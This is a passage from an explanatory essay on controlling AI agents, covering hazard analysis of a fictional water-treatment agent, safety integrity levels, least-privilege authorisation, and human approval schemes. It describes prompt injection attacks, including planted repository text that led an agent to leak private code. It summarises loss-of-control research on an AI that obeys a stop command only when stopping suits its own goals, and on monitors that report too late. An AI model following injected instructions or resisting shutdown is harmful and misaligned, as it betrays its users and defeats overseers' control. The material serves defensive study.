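| AI agent | Sets the chlorine rate | Flow, cloudiness, residual chlorine |
| Pump controller | Changes the pump's speed | Pump speed |

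Just drawing the structure can reveal weaknesses. Leveson considered whether the testing laboratory in Ontario should report only to the local utility or also directly to the environment ministry. If the ministry depends on the utility for results, a utility under pressure can delay or falsify them, so direct reporting is safer. The fictional works has a similar problem if the operator sees only the readings that the agent passes on.

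The analysts then go through the agent's command for each kind of unsafe control action.

| Kind | Unsafe control action | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent does not raise the dose when a storm makes the river cloudy | If residual chlorine falls below 0.6 mg per litre, the pump adds 3.5 mg per litre whatever the agent commands |
| Given | The agent runs the pump when no water is flowing past it | The pump has no power unless the flow is at least 2,000 litres a minute |
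| Too late | The agent raises the dose 20 minutes after the cloudy water has passed the pump | The dose must rise within two minutes of a cloudy reading at the intake |
| Too long | The agent keeps the storm dose going after the river has cleared | A rate above 30 grams a minute lapses after an hour unless fresh readings still show a need |

One kind may include several actions. If the flow drops to 2,500 litres a minute and the agent orders the usual 20 grams, each litre receives 8 milligrams instead of 2. Limiting the agent to between 10 and 40 grams a minute would not alone have prevented any of these actions, since they can all happen within that range.

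In the last step, the analysts ask why the agent might miss the storm. Its process model may wrongly show that the water is fine, and each possible reason for this calls for a different remedy. Slime on the chlorine sensor could produce a false reading, and the remedy is a second sensor of another type. The agent could ignore a correct reading because an operator told it last week that the sensor was unreliable, and the remedy is an expiry time on such instructions. The reading could come too late, because water takes half an hour to pass through the tank, and the remedy is to measure further upstream. Or nobody may have installed an instrument at the intake, and the remedy is to add one.

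Leveson and Thomas give a real example of such a mismatch. An aircraft's brake controller may wrongly register that the aircraft has stopped, because the measured wheel speed can briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid system is working.

The agent's command can also be correct but have no effect. If the chlorine tank is empty, the pump turns but adds nothing, and an agent that assumes its last command worked will not detect the failure. Measuring the flow of chlorine would reveal it. To cover sabotage, analysts also ask whether an attacker could cause each scenario, for example by sending the agent false readings.

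The same questions apply to people. An operator may fail to take over because the alarm has been false forty times this month. A manager may widen the agent's range during a drought and forget to narrow it again. Leveson's Ontario analysis includes a simulation of such slow changes, in which budget cuts reduce oversight, which in turn reduces training and inspection. Accidents increase only after a delay, so the cuts can look harmless for years.

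### Protective functions and integrity levels

The last step shows that the limit on low residual chlorine is flawed, because it relies on the chlorine sensor, and a fouled sensor is one reason the agent might underdose. Functional safety, an older branch of engineering, deals with this problem by adding protective functions that are separate from the control loop. Each one detects a dangerous condition and brings the process to a safe state. IEC 61508 is the general international standard, and IEC 61511 applies it to process plants. At the waterworks, a protective function might be an automatic trip, made up of its own sensor, a small logic unit and a valve that closes the outlet when the chlorine is too low.

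Engineers rate a protective function that they seldom need by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not work when called upon. For a single device with hidden faults that only a test reveals, a common approximation is

PFD ≈ failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2

If a sensor fails 0.02 times a year and technicians test it once a year, its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01. The calculation divides by 2 because each fault stays hidden for half a year on average. Testing every two years would double the PFD.

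IEC 61508 groups these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs):

| Level | PFD | Factor by which it reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The level applies to the whole function, so a highly reliable logic unit cannot make up for an unreliable valve. These figures apply to functions with at most one demand a year. For functions in more frequent or continuous use, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead.

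Suppose the dosing control fails and lets the chlorine fall too low 0.1 times a year. An alarm sounds, and in one case in ten the operator does not respond in time. The trip then fails in one case in a hundred. The expected accident rate is

0.1 a year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

or one accident in 10,000 years. Thomas points out that simply multiplying the probabilities in this way assumes that the safeguards fail independently.

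Now suppose the agent, the alarm and the trip all use the same chlorine sensor, which starts to read too high 0.02 times a year. When it does, the agent cuts the dose, and neither the alarm nor the trip activates. Unless somebody notices by other means, this single fault causes the accident. The accident rate is then at least 0.02 a year, or one in 50 years, which is 200 times higher than before. If the trip had its own sensor of the same quality, a fault in that sensor would matter only if the dosing also failed before the next test.

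Adding a second device also helps less than the multiplication suggests if one cause can disable both, such as slime that grows on every sensor in the tank. Engineers often allow for this by assuming that a fraction β of failures affects both devices. If two trips each have a PFD of 0.01 and β is 5 percent, the chance that both fail is roughly

0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0006

which is six times the 0.0001 that full independence would give.

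An AI agent can make safeguards depend on each other in ways that don't appear on a wiring diagram. If it also writes the operator's summaries, the same misreading that causes it to underdose may cause it to report that nothing is wrong. In that case, the operator fails to respond nearly every time instead of one time in ten, and the accident rate rises almost tenfold even though every instrument works.

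### Learned models in safety functions

Under IEC 61511, designers may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years) unless the system itself meets the standard. The waterworks calculation uses a rate close to this limit, 0.1 failures a year. An AI agent can therefore replace a conventional dosing controller without having an integrity level, provided that the protective functions don't depend on it. Designers still need to know how often its failures will require those functions to act. If the agent lets the chlorine fall once a year instead of once in ten years, and the alarm and trip stay the same, the accident rate rises tenfold, to one in 1,000 years.

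Putting a learned model inside the protective function is harder to justify. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions AI mainly as a technique for correcting faults, and advises against it at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, distinguishes AI that makes decisions within a safety function, AI that engineers use only to develop one, AI outside the function that can still affect it, and AI separate enough to have no effect. It also divides AI technologies into three classes: those that engineers can assess with existing safety standards, those that need additional methods, and those for which no known methods are sufficient. The report offers only guidance, but ISO and IEC intend its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to set requirements.

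The European Union's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, sets requirements for control systems with "self-evolving" behaviour or logic, meaning systems that change how they work. Such a system must not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. Software that performs safety functions must record data about its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep this data for a year.

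The regulation also requires manufacturers to set the limits of safety functions in their risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. If a self-evolving component uses machine learning to perform a safety function, an outside body has to assess it before sale. The regulation therefore bases limits on the hazard analysis, as advocates of this view recommend. It applies only to machinery, such as industrial robots, so it doesn't cover a software agent that restarts servers.

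Critics object that integrity levels are better suited to hardware that wears out than to behaviour that a model has learned. Valves stick more or less at random, and maintenance records for thousands of valves show how often. A learned model tends to go wrong on particular kinds of input, so its probability of failure on demand depends on which demands arise.

Testing can estimate a model's probability of failure on demand (PFD). A model that handles 300 demands without failure has a PFD below 0.01 with about 95 percent confidence, because a model with a PFD of 0.01 would pass all 300 only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). To show a PFD below 0.0001 with the same confidence, it would have to pass about 30,000 demands. But this calculation assumes that future demands resemble the tests, so success in 300 ordinary rainstorms is weak evidence about a flood that washes sewage into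 the river.

Conventional software has a similar problem, since a programming error also produces the same wrong result every time. IEC 61508 therefore specifies how developers should write and check the software, with stricter methods at higher safety integrity levels. Many of these methods rely on tracing each piece of code to a requirement, which engineers cannot do with a model's weights.

Supporters of the standards can reply that the protective function usually doesn't need a learned model. A trip for low chlorine, for example, requires only a sensor and a threshold. This is a good answer for most process plants, but it doesn't help where only a learned model can recognise the hazard, as when a child steps in front of a car and no simple threshold on a camera image will detect it.

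### Comparisons with older methods

Functional safety assumes somebody has already identified the dangerous conditions. Engineers have traditionally done this by looking for failures. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and branch down to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In failure modes and effects analysis, they ask what happens if each component fails. Thomas objects that fault trees give analysts no systematic way to find causes and no rule for when to stop looking. His example is a tree for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The part he reproduces omits the fairly obvious possibility that an alert appears and the air traffic controller doesn't see it.

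Leveson tested STPA on TCAS II, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. She compared her results with a fault tree that the research organisation MITRE had produced for the US aviation regulator. The tree covered a single hazard, a near mid-air collision, and had nearly 300 boxes. She chose this tree because it was the best she had seen for a complex system with a lot of software.

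Both analyses began with the incorrect control actions of each component, but STPA identified more of them and examined their causes in more detail. Some of the tree's branches ended with a note that the fault depended on human factors. One ended with a pilot taking the wrong action because of the traffic display, whereas STPA also covered what information might be missing or misleading, and why.

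The fault tree also lacked the scenario behind the worst accident involving TCAS, a collision over Lake Constance. One crew received conflicting instructions from TCAS and the air traffic controller, and followed the air traffic controller. Analysts using STPA look for such conflicts whenever two controllers, human or automated, can command the same thing. Leveson acknowledges that she knew about the accident and that hindsight may have influenced her analysis. She was also testing her own method on a single system.

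In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas go further and claim that in every comparison made, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, in much less time and for much less money. They add that in some cases the analysts did not know an accident had happened, and only STPA found its cause. Such blind trials would be strong evidence, but the handbook gives no figures for them and refers readers to workshop presentations. The TCAS comparison supports the narrower claim that STPA finds causes in software, people and coordination that a good fault tree can miss, though a count of causes does not show how many accidents either method would prevent.

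### Losing control of AI systems

AI safety researchers have recently begun to apply STPA to loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) consider a control loop in which people control a process that contains an AI system, and list ways each part of the loop could fail. They observe that an AI system can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still lead to a hazard. In one scenario, the AI system has goals different from those its designers intended, and obeys a command to stop only if stopping doesn't interfere with those goals. The people in charge have a working switch, but their process model is mistaken because they assume the system shares their goals.

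Barrett and colleagues study only a simple loop in normal operation. They leave out groups of AI agents and systems that modify their own training, and they do not compare STPA with other methods. It is still unknown whether the approach works for AI systems far more capable than people. Barrett and colleagues suggest that if no effective control structure is possible for such a system, the analysis could at least show designers that they should not build it.

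*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) offers a more concrete case, in which AI agents write code inside the company that develops them. It uses public documents to model a generic developer. The control structure has a safety team, a software engineer and the agent, all acting on the company's code. In one unsafe control action, the safety team shuts down an agent only after it has produced harmful output. The team may have noticed the problem but have to wait for a decision, or the warning may still be in a queue. In both cases the stop command works, and a test of the AI model alone would not find the delay.

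Carlucci and colleagues also examined the developers' published safety frameworks with a related method meant for early designs. They found a named controller with authority to expand an AI system's deployment, but none with authority to reduce it. Someone inside a company may well have this authority, so the finding concerns what developers disclose. They used a third method to examine how ordinary work can weaken safeguards over time. They found, for example, that a monitor that reviews an agent's session only after it ends may report its findings after the code is in use. They have not confirmed that any of these problems occur in practice, which would require data from inside a company.

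### Analysts' judgement and missing probabilities

Two teams could analyse the same waterworks and come up with different hazards, control structures and limits. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge this about their own study, but reply that all qualitative safety methods depend on judgement and that STPA leaves a written record others can check. Every limit refers back to an unsafe control action, and every unsafe control action to a hazard and a loss, so a reviewer can see where two teams diverged, but not what both missed. Barrett and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no hazard analysis technique can guarantee finding everything.

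Carlucci and colleagues also used language models to suggest scenarios and group them. This speeds up a large analysis, but they warn that it can skew which scenarios people consider. If the same kind of model later runs the plant, the analysis and the controller may have the same gaps.

STPA also gives no probabilities. It can produce hundreds of unsafe control actions, and the managers of a waterworks with money for one improvement need to know which matters most. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they could lead to, but this ranking does not distinguish a likely route to illness from a very unlikely one. They defend the lack of probabilities by arguing that the usual calculations treat failures as random events, which software errors and human decisions are not. For loss of control of AI systems, Carlucci and colleagues add that there has been no catastrophic case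 from which to estimate a rate, and that a number derived from public documents would look more precise than it is.

This defence is convincing for new kinds of systems, but much less so for pumps, valves and sensors, which have long failure records. At the waterworks, the two approaches complement each other. Using STPA, an analyst asks what happens if the chlorine sensor is wrong, and finds that the agent, the alarm and the trip all depend on it. The calculation then shows how much this shared dependence raises the probability of an accident. The increase is a strong reason to give the trip its own sensor before spending money on a better agent.

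## The case for granting only the authority a task needs

At the waterworks, analysts had to imagine how the agent might go wrong before they could write a limit. Computer security engineers argue that the surest limit is the one people set when they grant authority, because a controller cannot misuse a permission it does not hold. This approach needs less foresight. An agent with no password for the customer database cannot delete it, so nobody has to work out whether a bug, a false reading or an attacker might make it try.

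Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the rule of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) to limit the damage from an accident or error. Two other principles in their paper make it enforceable. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object, not only the first, and fail-safe defaults require it to refuse anything that nobody has explicitly allowed.

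Organisations mostly grant people more authority than each task needs. An accountant, for example, gets every permission that accountants ever need, because working out a new set for each task would take too long. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that companies now give AI agents permissions in the same way, although they no longer have to. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can read it and choose the permissions.

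An automated system can have much more authority than its task needs. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service where programmers store projects in repositories. With one common type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository its user can reach. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository.

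### The confused deputy

Denying someone a permission does not help if a program will use its own permission on their behalf. Norm Hardy described this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). The computer company Tymshare let customers run a Fortran compiler on a shared machine. The compiler had permission to write files in a system directory because it recorded usage statistics there, and Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them entered the name of the billing file. The compiler had permission to write to that file, though the customer did not, so it overwrote the billing records.

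The compiler acted for two parties, Tymshare and the customer, and had no way to keep their permissions separate. Hardy's solution was to require anyone who names a file to also supply the permission to use it. The customer could not have supplied permission for the billing file because they did not have it.

AI agents are prone to the same confusion because they read text from strangers while holding their users' permissions. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack in which instructions in a public repository led an agent to copy its user's private code and publish it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats prompt injection as an authorisation failure as well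 as a weakness of the model. The attacker acts with the user's authority, much as the Tymshare customer acted with the compiler's.

### One request through an authorisation system

Suppose the manager of an office building asks an AI agent to keep the third floor comfortable for a conference, from eight in the morning until four. A request from the agent might go through these steps:

1. The agent identifies itself to the building's systems under its own name, not the manager's.
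2. The authorisation system looks up the delegation. The manager has allowed this agent to change the third-floor setpoint on her behalf until four, and she holds that permission herself.
3. The language model reads the room temperature and writes a structured request, made up of a tool's name and its arguments, to set the third floor to 21 °C.
4. A policy engine, an ordinary program outside the model, compares the request with the rules and decides.
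5. A gateway between the agent and the heating system enforces the decision by blocking the request or letting it through.
6. For a permitted request, a credential service issues a digital token that works only for this setpoint and lapses within minutes. The gateway presents the token, so the model never handles it.
7. The gateway logs the request, the decision and the chain of delegation from the manager to the agent.

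The policy engine and gateway have to be outside the model because hidden instructions can change what a model decides, but not how a separate program compares 25 with 24. Surapani and colleagues want this check made at every tool call, since a correct login only establishes who is asking. They also want people to be able to trace each consequential action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. After reviewing 89 sources, they conclude that few documented deployments reliably achieve all three.

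Designers can limit the agent's scope at several levels.

| Level | Limit on the heating agent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent can see | The heating tool, but not the door locks | Any heating command on any floor |
| Individual calls | May change setpoints, but not switch off the boiler | Any setpoint |
| Arguments | Third floor only, 18–24 °C | Bad choices within the range |
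| Data returned | The floor's average temperature, not readings from each desk | Whatever the average reveals |
| Delegation to sub-agents | A sub-agent may read temperatures but not change them | False readings from the sub-agent |

Limits on returned data matter because an agent keeps the data even after its permission to read it ends. If the desk readings show who is at work, withdrawing access an hour later leaves that information in the agent's working memory.

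Existing systems handle delegation awkwardly. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, explain that OAuth, the standard most websites use to let one application act for a user, issues tokens whose contents stay fixed even when circumstances change. If an agent passes part of its work to a second agent, which passes part of that to a third, developers need several nested tokens. Ibrahim and Li propose storing each delegation as a relation that the system re-evaluates at every request, with conditions such as an expiry time or a requirement for secure hardware. Each delegation must be narrower than the one before, so a sub-agent never gains authority that the agent delegating to it did not give.

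### A policy for the heating agent

The manager's policy might have four rules:

- The agent may change one setpoint, the third floor's.
- The setpoint must stay between 18 and 24 °C.
- It may change by at most 1 °C in any half hour.
- The permission expires after eight hours, at 16:00.

The policy engine refuses everything else. If the setpoint is 20 °C at the start of the day, the engine treats these requests as follows.

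| Time | Request | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Third floor from 20 to 21 °C | Allowed |
| 09:10 | Third floor from 21 to 22 °C | Refused, because the setpoint was 20 °C less than half an hour ago |
| 09:35 | Third floor from 21 to 22 °C | Allowed |
| 09:40 | Second floor from 20 to 21 °C | Refused, because no rule covers the second floor |
| 10:10 | Third floor from 22 to 25 °C | Refused, because it is out of range and too large a change |
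| 16:05 | Third floor from 22 to 21 °C | Refused, because the permission has expired |

To enforce the rate limit, as in the refusal at 09:10, the engine has to store every setpoint from the past half hour and compare the new one with each of them. If it checked only the size of each change, it would allow six increases of one degree within a minute.

These rules prevent some harms completely, as long as every request goes through the gateway. The agent cannot turn the heating off in a frost, set the floor to 35 °C, or lower the hot-water temperature enough for bacteria to grow in the tank.

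Other harms remain possible. Suppose the setpoint is 18 °C on a Friday and the agent raises it by one degree every half hour from 13:00. It reaches 24 °C at 15:30, and every step is within the rules. The permission expires at 16:00, so even if the agent notices the waste at 16:05, it cannot lower the setpoint, and the empty floor stays at 24 °C for 64 hours, until 08:00 on Monday. If it is 4 °C outside and heat loss is proportional to the temperature difference, the floor uses about 43 percent more heat than it would at 18 °C (20 ÷ 14 ≈ 1.43).

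The manager could add a rule that returns the setpoint to 18 °C when the permission expires, and another that limits the day's total heat. But she has to anticipate the need for them, just as the analysts had to anticipate the storm at the waterworks. The permitted range also limits only the setpoint, not the air temperature. If the room sensor reads three degrees low, a permitted setpoint of 24 °C heats the room to 27 °C.

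Limiting authority to what a task needs is harder when several agents work together. One agent might have permission to run the heating and another to open the air vents whenever the air is stale. Both could stay within their limits while the building spends the afternoon heating air and blowing it outside. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that least privilege is insufficient for this reason, because reviewers check permissions one at a time and harm can come from the combination. An agent with no access to sensitive data may also be able to approve another agent's access.

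Parisel proposes drawing a graph of which agents can influence which others. It connects two agents if one can influence the other, either by writing something the other reads or by communicating directly, and if their combined permissions span sufficiently distant or sensitive parts of the organisation. Security staff then look for groups of connected agents that could together do what no single agent should be allowed to do. Because the graph shows possible rather than actual influence, it may flag many harmless pairs. Parisel illustrates it only with an invented company. Surapani and colleagues identify limits on cumulative effects as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation.

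### Policy engines in tests

Writing rules by hand for every task would take longer than doing many of the tasks. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write them. The model reads the user's task and lists the tool calls it needs, with conditions on their arguments. An ordinary program blocks any call that is not on the list. As the agent learns more, the language model proposes changes to the list, and a solver, a program that can prove logical statements, compares the old version with the new. A change takes effect at once if the new list allows nothing that the old one didn't, and otherwise needs approval.

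Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of tasks where attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, workplace messaging, travel and office work, attacks succeeded 39.9 percent of the time without Progent and 1.0 percent with it. On Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. A simpler defence, which hid unneeded tools but ignored the arguments passed to tools, let more attacks through and blocked more legitimate work than Progent did.

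In these tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to represent a careless user. The low attack rates therefore come from a language model that usually wrote sensible lists, not from the proof that authority cannot grow without approval, so they are not guaranteed. When a security-conscious person reviewed the initial list and every expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

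*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, a 2026 paper that examines Progent among other defences, argues that hand-written policies are error-prone and that hostile text in a tool's output may lead an update to relax the limits. Requiring approval before an update expands the agent's permissions addresses the second problem if the approver is careful. Shi and colleagues also tested attacks on the updates themselves, again approving everything, and the success rate rose only slightly. Neither the lists nor the approvals address attacks that change what an agent writes to its user without triggering a forbidden call.

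*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing rules for any kind of agent. Each rule has an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. For instance, when a household robot is about to pour a liquid, a rule checks whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet, and stops the robot if it isn't.

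In tests, the rules stopped simulated household robots from carrying out any of the hazardous instructions, which covered ten categories, including fire and electric shock. The robots' success rate on harmless tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. Self-driving software obeyed the traffic laws in all eight test scenarios. The checks took milliseconds.

For agents that write and run code, Wang and colleagues report that the rules caught over 90 percent of unsafe programs. By their counts, the agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333. Another 58 belonged to two categories in which the programs turned out not to contain the fault in question. Excluding those, the rules flagged about 91 percent. Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of the 333 harmless, so about one alarm in six was false.

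Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from descriptions of the dangers in the test sets, so the results show that the rule language can express such rules but are weaker evidence of how well it handles dangers nobody has described. When a language model wrote the rules from a few examples, they caught 87 percent of the risky programs the model had not seen and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios.

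### How much authority a task needs

Progent and AgentSpec block forbidden actions when an agent attempts them. In an evaluation published in September 2026, Noyan instead tries to remove unneeded credentials before the agent starts. The agent gets a permission only if the department's role allows it, a small language model predicts that the task needs it, and it does not form a forbidden pair with another permission. For example, an agent cannot have permission both to read the company database and to send email outside the company, unless its department's work requires both.

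Noyan tested this on 600 task descriptions for an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions, holding back 100 descriptions for the final test. Each permission counted for one to three points depending on its risk, for a total of 31. Limiting agents to their department's role removed 27.9 percent of those points on average. Adding the model's predictions raised the figure to 84.4 percent. Checking for forbidden pairs of permissions didn't reduce the total further, because the model never granted such a pair where the policy didn't allow it.

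The 84.4 percent is the share of permissions removed, so a system that refused everything would score 100. It does not measure how many attacks were blocked. The small model also left 23 percent of tasks without at least one permission they needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that the model would be fit for use only if that figure was below 10 percent and the model reached a set level of precision, and no version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, left only 11 percent of tasks without a permission they needed, but it granted something unnecessary in 42 percent of tasks, compared with 23 percent for the small model at similar settings. Noyan did not time the two models side by side, but cites published figures of up to several hundred milliseconds for models like the small one and 0.6 to 1 second before Haiku starts to answer.

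After the cuts, an average task kept 4.85 of the 31 risk points, and only 0.53 of these were for permissions it didn't need. Nearly nine-tenths of the remaining risk therefore came from permissions the task required. Even a perfect classifier would leave those in place, and a compromised agent could still misuse them.

### Permissions that cost more, lapse or shrink

An agent's needs change during a task, so a fixed set of permissions is usually too broad at some moments and too narrow at others. Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic" least privilege, in which an agent starts with a small baseline and can temporarily gain more permissions, up to a maximum its owner sets. Each addition has a time limit and draws on a budget that refills slowly. The agent can see in advance how much of the budget each option would use, which gives it a reason to choose the less powerful tool and to return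 permissions early.

The price rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. Parkinson and colleagues forbid an agent to have untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside in the same session. Leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests, the cost per minute is

cost = total weight of borrowed permissions × 1 ÷ (1 − p)

where p is the share of the forbidden combination that the agent already has or would have after the loan. Reading has a weight of 1 and writing a weight of 3. An agent that has read public comments, which count as untrusted input, has one of the three elements, so borrowing permission to read public code costs 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write public code as well adds an outside channel, and the cost rises to (1 + 3) × 3 = 12. No budget buys the third element. An element also counts for the rest of the session, even after the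 agent returns the permission, because the agent may remember what it read.

In a simulated attack, hidden instructions made an agent request one private repository after another, and it obtained eight before its budget ran too low for a ninth. The ban on the combination stopped it from publishing anything. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the idea, so the simulation does not show how real agents would behave. They say that nobody yet knows whether agents would respond to prices. They also acknowledge that the budget limits how long an agent holds authority, not how much harm it does, since an agent can leak a secret in seconds.

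*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) ties an agent's authority to the evidence that justified it. If engineers tested a trading agent in calm markets, their results no longer justify the same authority in a crash, even though the agent hasn't changed. The system then reduces the agent's limits or requires human approval until suitable evidence is available again. The heating agent might similarly lose part of its range in weather colder than any in its tests.

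Shajari's system also handles delays between approval and action. Suppose it approves an order under version 41 of the agent's limits, but while the order waits in a queue, new evidence lowers the limits and creates version 42. A worker that relied on the earlier approval would still send the order. Shajari's gateway checks the version number just before sending and rejects the order. Shajari tested such scenarios with a simulated broker, which shows that the software can follow its design in one field. Deciding which evidence stops applying, and when, is harder and still requires people to write down their assumptions in advance.

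### Who should set the limits

No single organisation controls all these steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, has a companion report on agents that puts least privilege first among its ten principles. It divides the work in this way:

- Companies that develop agents should tie permissions to the current task instead of to the agent's lasting identity, define which actions are out of scope altogether, and build in rate limits and a check before each tool is used.
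- Organisations that deploy agents should adapt the scope to their own setting, decide which actions need fresh authorisation, and avoid giving agents excessive access to the computers they run on.
- Cloud platforms should provide isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks.

Isolation must restrict both network and file access, because an agent that can reach the network can send files out, and one that can alter system files may be able to restore its own network access. According to the report, developers lose control of these settings when people download an agent and run it themselves, which shifts much of the responsibility to the deployer. The report describes least privilege as a principle that governments are beginning to agree on but that is not yet a legal requirement. Noyan's results suggest that it is still difficult to tie permissions to each task without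 interrupting many tasks.

### What people mean and what permissions express

The building manager asked for a comfortable floor, but her policy only mentions temperatures and hours. Critics of least privilege argue that this gap is unavoidable because computers check actions rather than the purposes people delegate. Wang and colleagues found such a gap when they gave a language model the guideline that a robot should not pour liquids where the result would be unsafe. The model wrote a rule against all pouring, which would also have stopped the robot from watering the plants. Another of its rules, meant to keep unsuitable objects off the stove, did not cover a kettle full of wine.

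One reply is to define finer permissions. In Noyan's tests, a single permission to read the database accounted for a quarter of all unnecessary grants, because it covered both harmless and sensitive records. He recommends splitting it by sensitivity. He also estimated that replacing the model's predictions about external email with a fixed list would have reduced the share of tasks left without enough permissions from 21 to 18 percent and made the grants more precise. Ibrahim and Li suggest limiting which resources an agent can reach, since nobody can list every action it might invent. Both replies reduce the gap, but neither lets a computer check whether a permitted action serves the user's purpose.

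Some tasks are also ambiguous at the start. Shi and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. Nobody can know which permissions this requires until the agent opens the email, and an attacker can plant a request there too. Progent can start with narrow permissions and require approval for more, but then the approver has to distinguish Alice's requests from the attacker's. In practice, many tasks are clearer. Even when its permissions were fixed at the start, Progent greatly reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo.

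The most practical objection to narrow permissions is that they are tiresome, so people grant broad ones to get on with their work. Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated this in 1975, when they listed ease of use among their principles. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93 percent of its coding agent's permission requests, although many of those requests may have been reasonable. Designers can make systems ask less often. On AgentDojo, only 6 percent of Progent's updates needed approval. In the simulated attack on private repositories, the elastic system combined 22 requests into one question, which made the pattern much easier to notice. It would also suggest adding repeatedly borrowed permissions to an agent's baseline, but Parkinson and colleagues warn that a series of reasonable additions can make the baseline too broad.

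Refusing a command can be dangerous when an agent controls a physical process. Noyan treats a missing permission as an inconvenience, because an attacker can't use a permission the agent doesn't have. This is fair for office work, but if the heating agent's permission expires during a frost while the setpoint is too low, the rule blocks the command that would protect the pipes. A missing command also caused the harm at the chemical reactor in England. The heating system therefore needs a safe default that takes over when the permission runs out.

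## The case for keeping the final decision with a person

If the heating agent's permission runs out during a frost, the building manager can turn the heating up herself. People who want a person to keep the final decision argue that every automated system needs someone like her, who can depart from the rules and be held accountable for it.

This view has a moderate and a strong form. In the moderate form, an automated system may act, but a person must be able to approve, override or stop anything with serious consequences. In the strong form, some control loops should stay open, so that the AI system only advises and a person decides and acts. At the waterworks, a moderate design would let the agent change the chlorine dose while an operator watched. In a strong design, the agent would only display a recommended dose, which the operator could enter or ignore.

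### Context, responsibility and legitimacy

People often know things that no sensor measures. If a lorry driver phones the waterworks to say he has spilled diesel into the river, the operator can close the intake, even if the works has no diesel sensor and nobody has written a rule about phone calls. Language models have narrowed this advantage, since one could be given a transcript of the call. But an operator who knows the river and the local hauliers may find it easier to judge whether the caller is telling the truth.

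Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues for the strong form in ground combat. He accepts that weapons that choose their own targets may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. In a city street, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos argues that a computer can compare the image with learned patterns but cannot judge what the child intends, and that more data will not change this.

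Ramos's main example comes from Afghanistan in 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in one place. He authorised his soldiers to fire, they engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks an AI system that compared the sensor feeds might have flagged a contradiction, but he still wants a person to make the decision.

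The incident is weak evidence that people judge better than machines, because an experienced officer with good information made the mistake. It better illustrates responsibility, because Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision had been his. An officer can explain a decision, learn from it and face punishment for it, whereas court-martialling a program would serve no purpose. This argument would still apply if AI systems made fewer mistakes than people.

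Legitimacy is a separate reason. Suppose a drought forces the waterworks to cut off water to one district for a day. The agent might correctly work out which district would be harmed least, but residents could still reasonably want the decision to come from someone they can question, appeal to or vote out.

### Four arrangements

Designers can involve a person in four main ways, which differ in what happens if the person does nothing:

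- **Approval before each action.** The controller proposes an action and waits. If nobody answers, nothing happens.
- **Veto within a time window.** The controller announces an action and carries it out after a set time unless someone objects. If nobody answers, the action goes ahead.
- **Supervision with a stop control.** The controller acts without announcing each step, while a person watches and can interrupt it. If nobody intervenes, it carries on.
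- **Takeover on request.** The controller runs the process until it detects a situation it cannot handle, and then asks a person to take over. If nobody does, the system needs some other way to stay safe.

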